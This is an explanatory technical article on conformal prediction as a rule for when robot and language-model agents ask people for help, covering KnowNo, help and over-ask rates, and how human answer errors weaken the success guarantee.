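# Help requests under conformal guarantees: how often agents interrupt people, and whether the answers can be trusted

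## How an agent with a conformal guarantee decides to ask for help

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options containing the right one with a probability the user chooses. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed it in the 1990s, as Bellotti and Zhao recount in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025). Roboticists and builders of AI agents use it to decide when a machine should stop and ask a person. The machine acts if the set holds one option and asks if it holds several. This guarantees the success rate the user chose, provided the person answers correctly.

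The first system to do this with a language model as the planner was KnowNo, a robot planner from Princeton University and Google DeepMind. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces it with a kitchen example. A person tells a robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. The language model gives a score of 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave and 0.41 to putting the metal bowl there. Two other plans, which send a bowl to the recycling or the landfill bin, get 0.08 and 0.03. Only the two microwave plans score above the cutoff of 0.21, so the robot asks which bowl the person meant.

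### From an instruction to a question

KnowNo first gives the language model a text prompt with the objects the robot has detected, the instruction, and a few worked examples from other scenes. The model writes four candidate next steps that differ in meaning. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It then prompts the model to name the correct letter and uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as that option's score. Ren and colleagues use letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, so a long correct plan could score below a short wrong one.

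KnowNo uses these scores to rank and filter the options, with a cutoff set from earlier tasks whose right answers are known. The options at or above the cutoff form the prediction set. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, and a model may give 0.9 to options that are right only half the time.

KnowNo can ask the person a question instead of listing the options in that set. For example, if the robot is sorting food by the person's taste and cannot tell whether peanut butter belongs on the plate for liked or disliked items, KnowNo can ask whether the person likes peanut butter. If the set includes "an option not listed here" and that option is the right one, the person supplies the missing action.

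Later systems keep this structure. The robot planner in *CoFineLLM* (2025) builds its sets by the same procedure, and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses the same formula for a robot that asks its user about every plausible action. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that debate exam questions. If one option survives, the system acts on it automatically. If several survive, they go to a person, and if none survive, the system triggers a full manual review.

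### Setting the cutoff

To calibrate the robot, its designers collect $N$ tasks of the kind it will meet and label the right option in each. For every task they compute a nonconformity score, which is one minus the confidence the model gave to the right option:

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the description of task $i$, $y_i$ is its right option and $\hat f$ is the model's confidence. A high score means that the model rated the right option poorly. The user then picks an error target ε, the failure rate they are willing to accept. The threshold $\hat q$ is the empirical quantile of the scores at level

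$$\frac{\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil}{N}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In other words, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$. For a new task $x$, the prediction set contains every option $y$ with $\hat f(x)_y \ge 1-\hat q$.

A small case can be done by hand. Suppose there are 20 calibration tasks. One of them is another of KnowNo's examples, in which an apple and a dirty sponge lie on the counter and the person asks the robot to dispose of "it" because it is rotten. The model gives 0.56 to putting the apple in the compost, which is right, so this task contributes a score of 0.44. The other 19 scores are invented for illustration. In order, the 20 scores are:

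0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.12, 0.16, 0.19, 0.23, 0.28, 0.32, 0.39, 0.44, 0.48, 0.53, 0.60, 0.66, 0.73, 0.79, 0.90, 0.95

With ε = 0.15, the position is 21 × 0.85 = 17.85, rounded up to 18. The 18th score is 0.79, so the cutoff is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21, the same as in the microwave example. Both bowls pass the cutoff, so the robot asks. Suppose a new task has the same scores as the apple task. The next-best option, putting the sponge in the landfill bin, scores 0.20, just below the cutoff, so the robot composts the apple without asking.

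If the user tightens ε to 0.10, the position moves to 19 and the cutoff drops to 0.10. Three options now remain in the set for the apple task, so the robot asks about an instruction that most people would find clear. This is over-asking, which means requesting help on a task the agent could have done alone. At ε = 0.04, the formula gives position 21, but there are only 20 scores. Every option then enters every set, and the robot asks every time. The user therefore has to balance interruptions against failures when choosing ε. Princeton Engineering (2024) gives the example that a user would tolerate far fewer errors from a surgical robot than from one that tidies a living room.

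Angelopoulos and Bates give a short proof that this works in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The right option in a new task also has a nonconformity score, which is still unknown. If the new task comes from the same source as the calibration tasks, that score is equally likely to land in any of the 21 gaps around the 20 sorted calibration scores (ignoring ties). Eighteen of those gaps lie below the 18th score, so the set includes the right option with probability 18/21, or 85.7%. This probability is called coverage. Without the extra 1 in the formula, the threshold would be the plain 85th percentile, which is the 17th score, and coverage would be only 17/21, or 81%.

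Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the coverage guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the prediction sets are large. Larger sets mean more questions from a robot. When Ren and colleagues switched KnowNo to GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of content, it still reached its target because it asked for help more often.

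### An average over tasks

The 85% is an average over many tasks, so it can hide consistent failure on one kind of task. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. A method that always covers the larger group and never covers the smaller one has 90% coverage. Likewise, a kitchen robot could meet a 90% target while failing at every task that involves the stove, if those tasks make up a tenth of its work. Designers can calibrate separately for groups they name in advance, but in the most general case no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input.

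Wang and colleagues warn that an answer can be wrong even when it is the only option in the set, because the guarantee does not hold separately for sets of each size. In one KnowNo example, someone told the robot to put the soda in the drawer, in a kitchen with two drawers and both a Coke and a Sprite on the counter. The set contained only the plan to put the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot had no reason to ask. That happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the language model's bias towards the top drawer. If the person had meant the middle drawer, the robot would have made the mistake without giving anyone the chance to correct it.

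The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, but a designer normally has only one. With 20 calibration tasks and ε = 0.15, coverage follows a Beta distribution that gives roughly a 9% chance that the robot's true coverage is below 75%. KnowNo therefore uses 400 calibration tasks and a stricter target than the user requested. For a requested ε of 0.15, it uses about 0.11. The user's target then holds with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set, but the prediction sets are somewhat larger. Labelling 400 single-step tasks took about an hour and a half.

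The guarantee depends on new tasks resembling the calibration tasks. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration tasks together with the new one would not change their joint distribution. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) broke this condition by calibrating language models on their own answers and then exposing them to other agents that unanimously gave a wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74% overall, and from 87% to 47% on questions where the model had low confidence. Someone who monitored only the overall average would have missed the larger drop.

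### From coverage to task success

The user cares whether the right bowl ends up in the microwave, and Proposition 1 of Ren and colleagues connects this to coverage, which concerns what is in the set. Suppose a robot makes one decision per task, builds its sets with coverage of at least 1 − ε, and asks for help whenever the set does not contain exactly one option. Then, with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, it completes at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks from the same distribution. KnowNo uses δ = 0.01, which gives the 99% above.

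To see why, consider how a task can end:

- The set contains only the right option. The robot acts alone and succeeds.
- The set contains the right option and at least one other. The robot asks, and succeeds if the person picks the right one.
- The right option is missing from the set. The robot either acts alone on a wrong option or asks a person who finds nothing suitable and halts it. Both count as failures.

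Write $C$ for the set, $y$ for the right option and $a$ for help accuracy, the probability that the person picks the right option when the robot asks and that option is in the set. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(C=\{y\}) + a\cdot P(y\in C,\ |C|>1).$$

If $a = 1$, the two terms on the right add up to the coverage, $P(y \in C)$, which is at least 1 − ε. The guarantee about sets therefore becomes a guarantee about tasks only if the person never picks wrongly. With any lower value of $a$, some of the tasks that the set covered will fail anyway. The second term is often large. In KnowNo's simulations at ε = 0.15, the robot asked for help on 18% to 79% of tasks, depending on the kind of ambiguity.

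The faithful-help assumption is that the person picks the right option whenever it is in the set and stops the robot when it is not. If the set has no right option, stopping the robot and picking a wrong option both count as failures, so the person's choice doesn't affect the formal success rate. The choice still matters a lot in practice, because a halted kitchen robot is a nuisance, while one that puts a metal bowl in the microwave may start a fire.

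By the second part of Proposition 1, if the model's scores are true probabilities, no other scheme with the same completion rate has a smaller average set. A smaller average set doesn't necessarily mean fewer interruptions, because the robot asks the person once whether the set has two options or five. Ren and colleagues leave to future work the more direct goal of producing as many one-option sets as possible.

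If a robot had 85% coverage at each step of a three-step task, and the steps were independent, it would get through all three only about 61% of the time. Its earlier actions also change what it sees later, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that standard conformal methods do not directly cover such history-dependent tasks. To make the guarantee cover the complete task, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences. It represents each calibration task by the lowest confidence that the model gave to a right option at any step, and applies the resulting cutoff at every step.

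Faithful help is a stronger requirement in multi-step tasks because the calibration sequences contain only correct earlier actions. A wrong answer at step one puts the robot in situations unlike any it was calibrated on. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), which extends the approach to teams of robots, makes the same assumption about its users and gives the same warning. When several options are acceptable, the multi-step proof also requires the person to choose the one the model ranked highest. If someone would be happy with either a Coke or a Sprite and picks the lower-ranked one, the proof no longer applies, even though the answer is fine by ordinary standards.

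Ren and colleagues adopt the assumption in their experiments, so the success rates they report do not test it. They list it as a limitation and suggest that future research bring human error into the conformal framework. Their primary limitation is that the guarantee assumes the text describes the scene correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action. On their mobile robot, the physical action worked about 86% of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues more broadly that research on conformal methods has prioritized coverage over properties that human decision makers may care about more, such as the losses that result from their final decisions.

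### Choosing an option and approving an action

KnowNo asks people to choose. Many software agents also ask people to allow or refuse a single action the agent is about to take. The developer documentation for Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, describes both kinds of request. Claude can ask a clarifying question with two to four options when a task has several valid approaches. The software also pauses for permission before Claude uses a tool, for instance to delete a file or run a command, unless an earlier rule already allows or forbids it. Neither kind of request depends on a conformal threshold. A permission request need not reflect any doubt in the model, since it depends on the permission settings.

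The two kinds of request also require different work from the person. Someone who wanted the plastic bowl can answer "plastic or metal?" without inspecting anything. Someone who approves a command has to read it, work out what it would do and notice if something is wrong. A refusal may also leave the agent without a better plan, although Anthropic's interface lets the person add an explanation or edit the action. The wording of a request doesn't reliably show which kind it is. "Do you like peanut butter?" is a yes-or-no question, but the person is choosing between two plates, and either answer tells the robot what to do.

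Rubber-stamping an approval request means saying "yes" without examining it. When an agent asks a person to choose between options, the nearest equivalent is to take the one it ranked first without considering the others. The harm depends on the need rate, the share of requests in which the agent's first choice would have been wrong. A conformal agent asks when several options score well, so its need rate could be high. With scores of 0.44 and 0.41, for example, the first choice may be little better than a coin toss. A permission system that stops an agent before every routine command may have a very low need rate, in which case a person who always says yes will usually be right. Much of the evidence on how people handle frequent requests comes from approval requests, so it cannot be assumed to apply to a robot that asks a person to choose between bowls.

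## Experiments on how often conformal agents ask

The help rate, written h, is the share of decisions on which an agent asks a person. Users accept these interruptions in exchange for the guarantee. The rate depends on whether it is measured per step or per task. A robot that asks at one step in ten can still interrupt half of its tasks, so each figure below is labeled as per step or per task.

### KnowNo on physical robots

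Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in an office kitchen and at a sorting table. In the kitchen, a mobile robot picked objects off a counter and put them in a drawer or a bin. Each task involved one decision, and the success target was 85%. At the table, a robot arm sorted three toy foods per trial according to a person's tastes, only some of which appeared in its prompt. The success target was 75% for the whole trial.

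Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with two other planners. No Help always carries out the highest-scoring option. Simple Set treats the model's scores as true probabilities and adds options to a set, highest-scoring first, until their scores total the requested level. It has no guarantee, so they adjusted its level until it produced correct plans as often as KnowNo did in simulation.

| Setting | Planner | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average set size | Help rate |
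|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No Help | 62% | 51% | – | 0 |
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting | No Help | 41% | 38% | – | 0 |

In the kitchen, KnowNo asked 67 questions per 100 tasks and got 87 plans right, compared with 62 for No Help. That is about 2.7 questions for each additional correct plan. If the planners faced similar tasks, KnowNo corrected 25 of the 38 plans that No Help got wrong by asking. It failed on the other 13, and the results don't show how often it asked before failing. The need rate was therefore roughly 37% to 57%, since the robot's first choice was wrong in 25 to 38 of the 67 requests. In the rest, the robot would have been right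 without asking.

The sorting robot asked at least one question in 46 of its 50 trials. If each trial took three steps, one per item, it averaged about 1.7 questions per trial. Simple Set asked in every trial, and when Ren and colleagues gave it the same nominal error target as KnowNo, it asked on 87% of steps.

Ren and colleagues deliberately wrote ambiguous instructions into the tasks, so these rates don't predict how often a robot would ask for help in an ordinary kitchen. In their tests of a two-armed robot, every instruction was ambiguous. For example, a person might ask for a mango without saying which side of the table they were standing on. With an 85% target, the robot asked for help on 92% of those tasks.

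### Stricter targets and weaker models

A stricter error target ε lowers the cutoff, so the agent asks for help more often. *CoFineLLM* reports a series of measurements on an agent that moves around a small grid, picking up keys, balls and boxes on written instructions. Gemma3-1B, a small language model trained for the task, chooses among six actions at each step.

| Success target | Steps with a question | Missions with at least one question |
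|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 29.7% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 50.2% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 61.7% |

Raising the target success rate from 95% to 96% adds a question to roughly one mission in nine that had none before. The agent also exceeded its targets. It succeeded on 97% of missions when the target was 85%, so the user was probably answering some questions that the target did not require.

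Weaker models also ask more. KnowNo's help rate on the kitchen tasks rose from 67% to 86% when GPT-3.5 replaced Google's PaLM 2, while the share of correct plans stayed at 87%. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* found a similar pattern with S-ATLAS, its planner for robot teams. At a 90% target, S-ATLAS asked on 4.4% of decisions with GPT-3.5, 8.9% with Llama 3 8B and 25% with Llama 2 7B. At 95%, the rates were 8.1%, 15.6% and 40%. Before its training, Gemma3-1B was confidently wrong so often that every set had to contain all six actions. The agent therefore asked at every step, and the guarantee held only because a person made every decision.

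The language models in these experiments are old or small by the standards of late 2026. The most capable is probably GPT-4 Turbo, in a version from November 2023. On the same tasks, a current model would presumably ask less often when the doubt comes from its own limits, but it still couldn't determine which of two bowls a person means if the instruction fits both. Suppose 60% of instructions leave two options equally likely, and a perfect model handles the other 40% without help. Guessing on an ambiguous task fails half the time, so a robot with a 15% error target can guess on at most 30% of all tasks. It has to ask about the remaining ambiguous tasks, which are another 30% of the total, however good the model is.

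### Questions about clear instructions

A help rate doesn't distinguish needless questions from necessary ones. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) therefore adds two measures. The over-ask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot asks for help. The overstep rate is the share of wrong choices among tasks where the robot is certain and acts without asking.

The method tries to improve the model's scores before the conformal step. It starts with 400 tasks whose valid options people have labelled. For each task, the language model writes an explanation of why those options are valid, which is saved in a searchable store. When a new instruction arrives, the planner retrieves the three most similar tasks with their explanations, and the model reasons about the new task in the same way before scoring the options. Right options then tend to score higher, so calibration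 can set a higher cutoff and fewer wrong options pass it.

Liang and colleagues compared this with KnowNo on 200 kitchen tasks that emphasized safety, using GPT-4 Turbo and an 85% target. The two conformal planners included the option the user wanted about equally often.

| Planner | Set contains the intended option | Help rate (per task) | Over-ask rate | Overstep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
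| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo asked for help on about half of the clear instructions, and the introspective planner did so on about one in sixteen. The introspective planner also had a lower overstep rate, but it acted alone on 37% of tasks, compared with 22.5% for KnowNo. Multiplying each share by the planner's overstep rate shows that, per 100 tasks, both planners took about 8 wrong actions without asking.

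The introspective planner's questions also had better options than KnowNo's. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, the help rate counts this as an ordinary request, even though the apple doesn't fit the instruction. Options that did not fit the instruction appeared in 51% of KnowNo's sets and 27.5% of the introspective planner's. Potentially unsafe options appeared in 7% and 3%, respectively.

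The last row of the table shows direct prediction, in which the model reasons in the same way but then states which options are valid, without a calibrated cutoff. This version asked slightly more often than the conformal one, but it never asked when the instruction was clear and was much more accurate, which is awkward for conformal methods. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since direct prediction comes with no guarantee.

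That drawback may be smaller than it sounds. The direct version missed the intended option on 7 of 200 tasks. If nobody had used those tasks to choose or tune the method, a binomial calculation would give 99% confidence that its miss rate on similar tasks is below about 8%, well under the 15% allowed. However, a user who wants 99% success cannot get it from the direct version by changing ε.

### Dividing decisions and training for smaller sets

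S-ATLAS reduces requests by making each decision smaller. A planner that treats two robots as one machine with 28 actions each has to choose among 784 combinations. S-ATLAS lets the robots choose in turn, each from its own 28 actions, with the earlier choices written into the prompt. The comparison was with a centralized planner built on KnowNo's method, for teams of two:

| Model and success target | S-ATLAS | Centralized planner |
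|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 80% | 16% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B, 90% | 29% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, 80% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, 90% | 8% | 30% |

The reported rates probably overstate S-ATLAS's advantage because of their units. S-ATLAS's rate is per individual robot decision, with two at every time step, while the centralized planner's may be per joint decision, with only one. If so, S-ATLAS with Llama 2 asked about 32 questions per 100 time steps at the 80% target, which is still about half the centralized planner's 62. The test was also small, with 20 missions that the researchers reran 50 times.

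An unsure S-ATLAS robot can also ask its teammates to choose again in a different order before it asks a person for help. In two of five missions where a three-robot team had been uncertain, one reordering removed the uncertainty.

*CoFineLLM* changes the model itself by adding a penalty to ordinary training, which rewards a model for giving the right action a high probability. When the right action is already in the prediction set and the strongest wrong action is also above the cutoff, the penalty trains the model to exclude the wrong action. Otherwise, training works only on accuracy. The cutoff moves as the model changes, so the procedure recalculates it at regular intervals.

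At a 95% target, the agent asked for help at 100% of steps before any training, 12.7% after ordinary training and 9.7% after conformal training. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training on the task. The extra penalty in conformal training reduced questions more on 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and a different grid, where it cut the help rate from 11.7% to 6% of steps and raised the share of missions with no questions from 59% to 72%.

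*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* improves the model's scores for the options by having it first consider what the user might want. In one example, a robot has to place a block in one of two holes, and the better choice depends on whether the user is left-handed. A vision-language model asked directly assigns nearly all its confidence to the right-hand hole. The paper's method has the model list possible intentions, rate each option under each intention, and average the results. The average gives some weight to the possibility that the user is left-handed, so the robot asks when it should. Over the whole test, coverage stayed high and the help rate fell.

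### Why the smallest sets do not give the fewest questions

KnowNo's scoring rule is meant to minimize the average size of the prediction set. This can conflict with asking the fewest questions, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a robot faces 100 tasks and the scores it gives the options are their true probabilities. On 50 of the tasks, two options are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. On the other 50, four are possible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The user wants the robot's prediction set to contain the right option on 90 of the 100 tasks.

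- With a cutoff of 0.15, every set has two options. The sets contain the right option on all 50 of the easier tasks and on 40 of the harder ones, 90 in total. The average set size is 2, and the robot asks 100 times.
- Suppose instead that the robot acts alone on the easier tasks and lists all four options on the harder ones. It is right on 40 of the first group, and the list contains the right option on all 50 of the second, again 90 in total. The average set size is 2.5, and the robot asks 50 times.

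The second robot's policy has larger sets but asks half as many questions. All ten of its failures happen on tasks where it acts alone, so nobody gets a chance to intervene. When the first robot's set lacks the right option, the robot has already stopped to ask, so the person can halt it.

Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, built a scoring rule for this problem. For a prediction set $C$, they start from the objective

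$$P(|C|>1) + \lambda\, E|C|$$

where the first term is the chance of a set with several options, the second is the average set size, and λ sets the balance between them. A very large λ gives back KnowNo's rule. With λ = 0, the agent acts on its top option if its confidence is high enough and otherwise lists every option there is. Their method, SOCOP, uses a value in between, which they choose on separate data. All the results below are for 95% coverage.

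| Test | Rule | Average set size | Sets with several options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Smallest sets | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| | SOCOP | 2.48 | 58.7% |
| | λ = 0 | 2.63 | 54.4% |
| Kidney cell images | Smallest sets | 2.65 | 78.8% |
| | SOCOP | 2.85 | 63.8% |
| | λ = 0 | 4.93 | 56.2% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Smallest sets | 2.27 | 46.6% |
| | SOCOP | 2.48 | 37.0% |
| | λ = 0 | 249 | 24.9% |

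On the exam questions, which have four options each, SOCOP would remove about one request in eight and lengthen the average list by only 0.05 options. The λ = 0 rule is impractical for photographs with a thousand possible labels, because a person cannot use a list that long. It might suit a robot with five options, where even the full list is short. No robot planner discussed here has been tested with either rule, so it is unknown how many requests they would remove in a kitchen.

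The λ = 0 rule is a calibrated confidence cutoff, and a designer who only needs the system to decide whether to act or ask may not need prediction sets. In their study of debating language models, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a plain confidence rule can match their conformal sets at intercepting wrong answers. The sets also give the reviewer a list of alternatives. At 95% coverage, the sets contained more than one option in 82% of the cases where the models had agreed on a wrong answer. The share of questions sent to a person varied by subject, and most law questions were sent.

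### Robot planners from 2026

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) minimize the help rate directly in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their R2-VLA system controls a robot arm with a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The model has no list of options to put in a set. A small added network predicts how far the model's next movement will be from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the predicted distance exceeds a threshold.

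To choose the threshold, Liu and colleagues run the robot on every calibration task with each candidate value and count the failures. A threshold passes if so few failures would be unlikely for a robot whose true failure rate was ε. They then pick the passing threshold with the fewest help requests. They have to try every candidate because a more cautious threshold does not always lead to more requests. An early correction changes what the robot meets afterwards, and can keep it out of a situation where it would have asked repeatedly.

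With 100 calibration tasks, ten candidate thresholds, ε = 0.15 and 95% confidence, a threshold passes this test only if the robot failed on six tasks or fewer. The robot must therefore succeed on at least 94% of calibration tasks, well above its 85% target, and it may have to ask for help more often to do so. More calibration tasks would narrow this gap.

Across three robot models and four groups of simulated tasks, R2-VLA raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a version that never asks. It met the user's target in most but not all settings.

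A low help rate can also indicate faulty calibration. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) studied agents that follow written directions through buildings. Most steps on a route are easy, and the agent assigns nearly all its confidence to the right move. If designers calibrate on steps pooled from all routes, the easy steps dominate, and the cutoff becomes so strict that only the top move passes. When calibrated this way with a 70% coverage target, two of the navigation models produced only one-option sets under two common scoring rules. Such an agent would never ask for help, and its coverage would fall short of the target.

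Feliren and colleagues instead calibrate on the worst step of each route, as KnowNo does for its multi-step tasks, and adjust the scores for the model's confidence at each step. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, average coverage of whole routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. Coverage fell below the target in buildings the agent had not seen.

The operator can also choose how large a set the agent may act on without asking. Raising that limit from one option to three would reduce the number of requests, but the agent would then act alone on sets with two or three options, where coverage doesn't guarantee that it picks the right action.

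### Who answered the questions

None of these experiments measured whether people answer correctly. KnowNo and S-ATLAS both rely on the faithful-help assumption. The "person" in Ren and colleagues' sorting task was a fixed list of likes (eggs and fruit) and dislikes (doughnuts and Skittles). In CoFineLLM's results, help counts as correct whenever the right action is in the set. In the navigation study, a simulated assistant that knew the right move gave the answers. R2-VLA received an expert's movement each time it asked.

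Liang and colleagues needed no answers to help requests, because they counted a task as a success if the prediction set contained what the user wanted. The tests of SOCOP used image and exam benchmarks and involved no people.

A help rate measures how many questions a person would face, but not how much work each one takes. A person can quickly choose between two bowls, while R2-VLA would need someone to supply the robot's next movement.

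## What wrong human answers do to the guarantee

The formula that turns coverage into task success also shows how much wrong answers cost. For a robot that makes one decision per task, it can be rearranged as

$$P(\text{success}) = P(y\in C) - (1-a)\,P(y\in C,\ |C|>1).$$

The first term is coverage, which is at least 1 − ε. The second is the share of tasks lost to wrong answers. The robot asks on a share h of tasks, so wrong answers can spoil at most h(1 − a) of them, and

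$$P(\text{success}) \ge 1-\varepsilon-h(1-a).$$

This bound comes from elementary algebra, not a published theorem. The nearest published result is a lemma in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025). It states that when experts always choose from a conformal set, their accuracy is at least the coverage level times the probability that their combined judgement favours the right option. The corresponding product, a(1 − ε), is also a lower bound on the success rate of a robot that sometimes acts alone, and it is higher than the first bound when h is greater than 1 − ε. For example, KnowNo's two-armed robot asked for help on 92% of tasks with a target success rate of 85%. With a = 0.9, the product guarantees 76.5% and the first bound guarantees 75.8%.

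KnowNo's kitchen robot also had an 85% target, and it asked for help on 67% of tasks. If people answer correctly nine times in ten, the guaranteed rate falls to 0.85 − 0.67 × 0.1, or about 78%. To guarantee 80%, people would have to be right 92.5% of the time. In the experiment the robot got 87% of plans right, so it would still get at least 80% right if people answered correctly nine times in ten. It completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes fumbled the physical action, and wrong answers at that rate would lower this to about 70%.

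The same rate of human error weakens the guarantee more when the robot asks for help more often. The table below applies the bound to the kitchen and to two groups of simulated tasks from Ren and colleagues, all with an 85% target. In one group, the instructions used unusual names for objects, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. In the other, they gave vague quantities, such as "a few blocks".

| Tasks | Help rate (per task) | Guaranteed success, a = 0.95 | a = 0.90 | a = 0.80 |
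|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual names | 18% | 84% | 83% | 81% |
| Kitchen | 67% | 82% | 78% | 72% |
| Vague numbers | 79% | 81% | 77% | 69% |

A wrong answer doesn't affect coverage, because the robot builds the prediction set before it asks, so the answer cannot change whether the set contained the right option. But when people can answer wrongly, coverage no longer implies task success. Coverage also doesn't help the person choose. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* points out that a prediction set has no measure of how credible each of its options is, so people have to find their own way of picking one.

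Like KnowNo, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that people answer correctly, so that reviewer errors do not obscure the effects of the threshold and the review budget. It describes the extension to imperfect reviewers as straightforward and leaves it to future work. The bound above is one such extension, but it treats the accuracy a as fixed. If accuracy falls as requests accumulate, the loss grows faster than the help rate.

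### A person who always accepts the first choice

In tasks with several acceptable options, KnowNo lists the set in order of the model's scores, so a person who doesn't check the options can pick the first one. If they always do, the robot carries out its own first choice on every task, as the No Help planner did. In the kitchen, correct plans would fall from 87% to about 62%, and the robot would still interrupt two tasks in three. At the sorting table, correct plans would fall from 76% to about 41%, and the robot would still ask at least one question in 92% of trials.

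The size of this loss depends on the need rate, which in the kitchen was between roughly 37% (0.25/0.67) and 57%.

The lower figure assumes that all 13 of KnowNo's wrong plans per 100 came from tasks it did alone. It would then have been wrong on 13 of 33 such tasks, or 39%, a slightly higher error rate than its first choices had on the tasks it asked about. If the model's scores carried any useful information, the true need rate was higher. All these figures are rough, because KnowNo and No Help ran on separate trials and part of the 25-point gap between them may be chance.

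Random guessing would usually be worse than rubber-stamping, since the model's first choice is normally better than a random one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes: an expert who always picks the right label when the set contains it, and a guesser who picks at random, and so is right half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. In KnowNo's simulated tasks with vague directions, such as "next to the green bowl", the robot asked for help on 69% of tasks and offered an average of about 2.8 options when it did. A guesser would be right a little more than a third of the time, and the success rate would fall to about 40%.

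### When asking lowers accuracy

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that sending a fixed group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. The model's accuracy on them is one minus the need rate. For the kitchen robot, this puts the break-even value of a between 54% and 63%, depending on where its failures occurred, so even a fairly careless person would improve on a robot that never asks.

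Yu and colleagues tested the result on a system with a much lower need rate. A classifier uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They set the penalty for a missed warm day at 100, for a false alarm at 3 and for a review at 1. With these penalties, their rule refers 44% of days to an expert, including many on which the classifier is very likely right.

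The classifier was right on 93% of the referred days, so the need rate was 7%. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, though the same reviewer would clearly help the kitchen robot. One who was right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy to 93.6%. Permission requests from software agents may be more like the river referrals than the kitchen robot's requests, if the action an agent proposes is usually fine.

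### Why a stricter target may not help

A user who sees too many failures might lower ε. This raises coverage, but it also raises the help rate h, and each added request is another chance for a wrong answer. The guaranteed rate improves only if each extra percentage point of coverage adds fewer than 1/(1 − a) percentage points to h, which is ten points when a is 0.9 and five when a is 0.8.

The help rates of the grid-world agent in *CoFineLLM* show what values this limit can take. The agent may ask several questions in one mission, so in the next table *a* is the share of missions with questions in which the person answers every question correctly.

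| Success target | Missions with a question | Guaranteed success, a = 0.9 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 7.8% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| 90% | 29.7% | 87.0% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 50.2% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 96% | 61.7% | 89.8% | 83.7% |

Raising the target from 95% to 96% lowers the guaranteed rate in both columns. Actual success would start to fall at a lower target, because with correct help the agent already completed 97% of missions at the 85% target. With a = 0.9, it would still complete at least 96% of missions at the 85% target, but only about 94% at the 96% target, even with perfect coverage.

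The extra questions help so little because the need rate falls as ε gets smaller. When ε is large, the agent asks mainly when several options have similar scores. When ε is smaller, it also asks when one option scores clearly highest, and that option is usually right. When ε is small enough, the agent asks about every task, so the need rate equals the agent's error rate. That rate was 38% in KnowNo's kitchen, where many instructions were ambiguous by design. It would be 2% for an agent that is right 98% of the time.

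If every prediction set contains every option, coverage is 100%, but the agent refers every task to a person, so its success rate equals that person's accuracy, a. An agent that is right 98% of the time on its own would succeed only 90% of the time if it referred every task to a person with a = 0.9.

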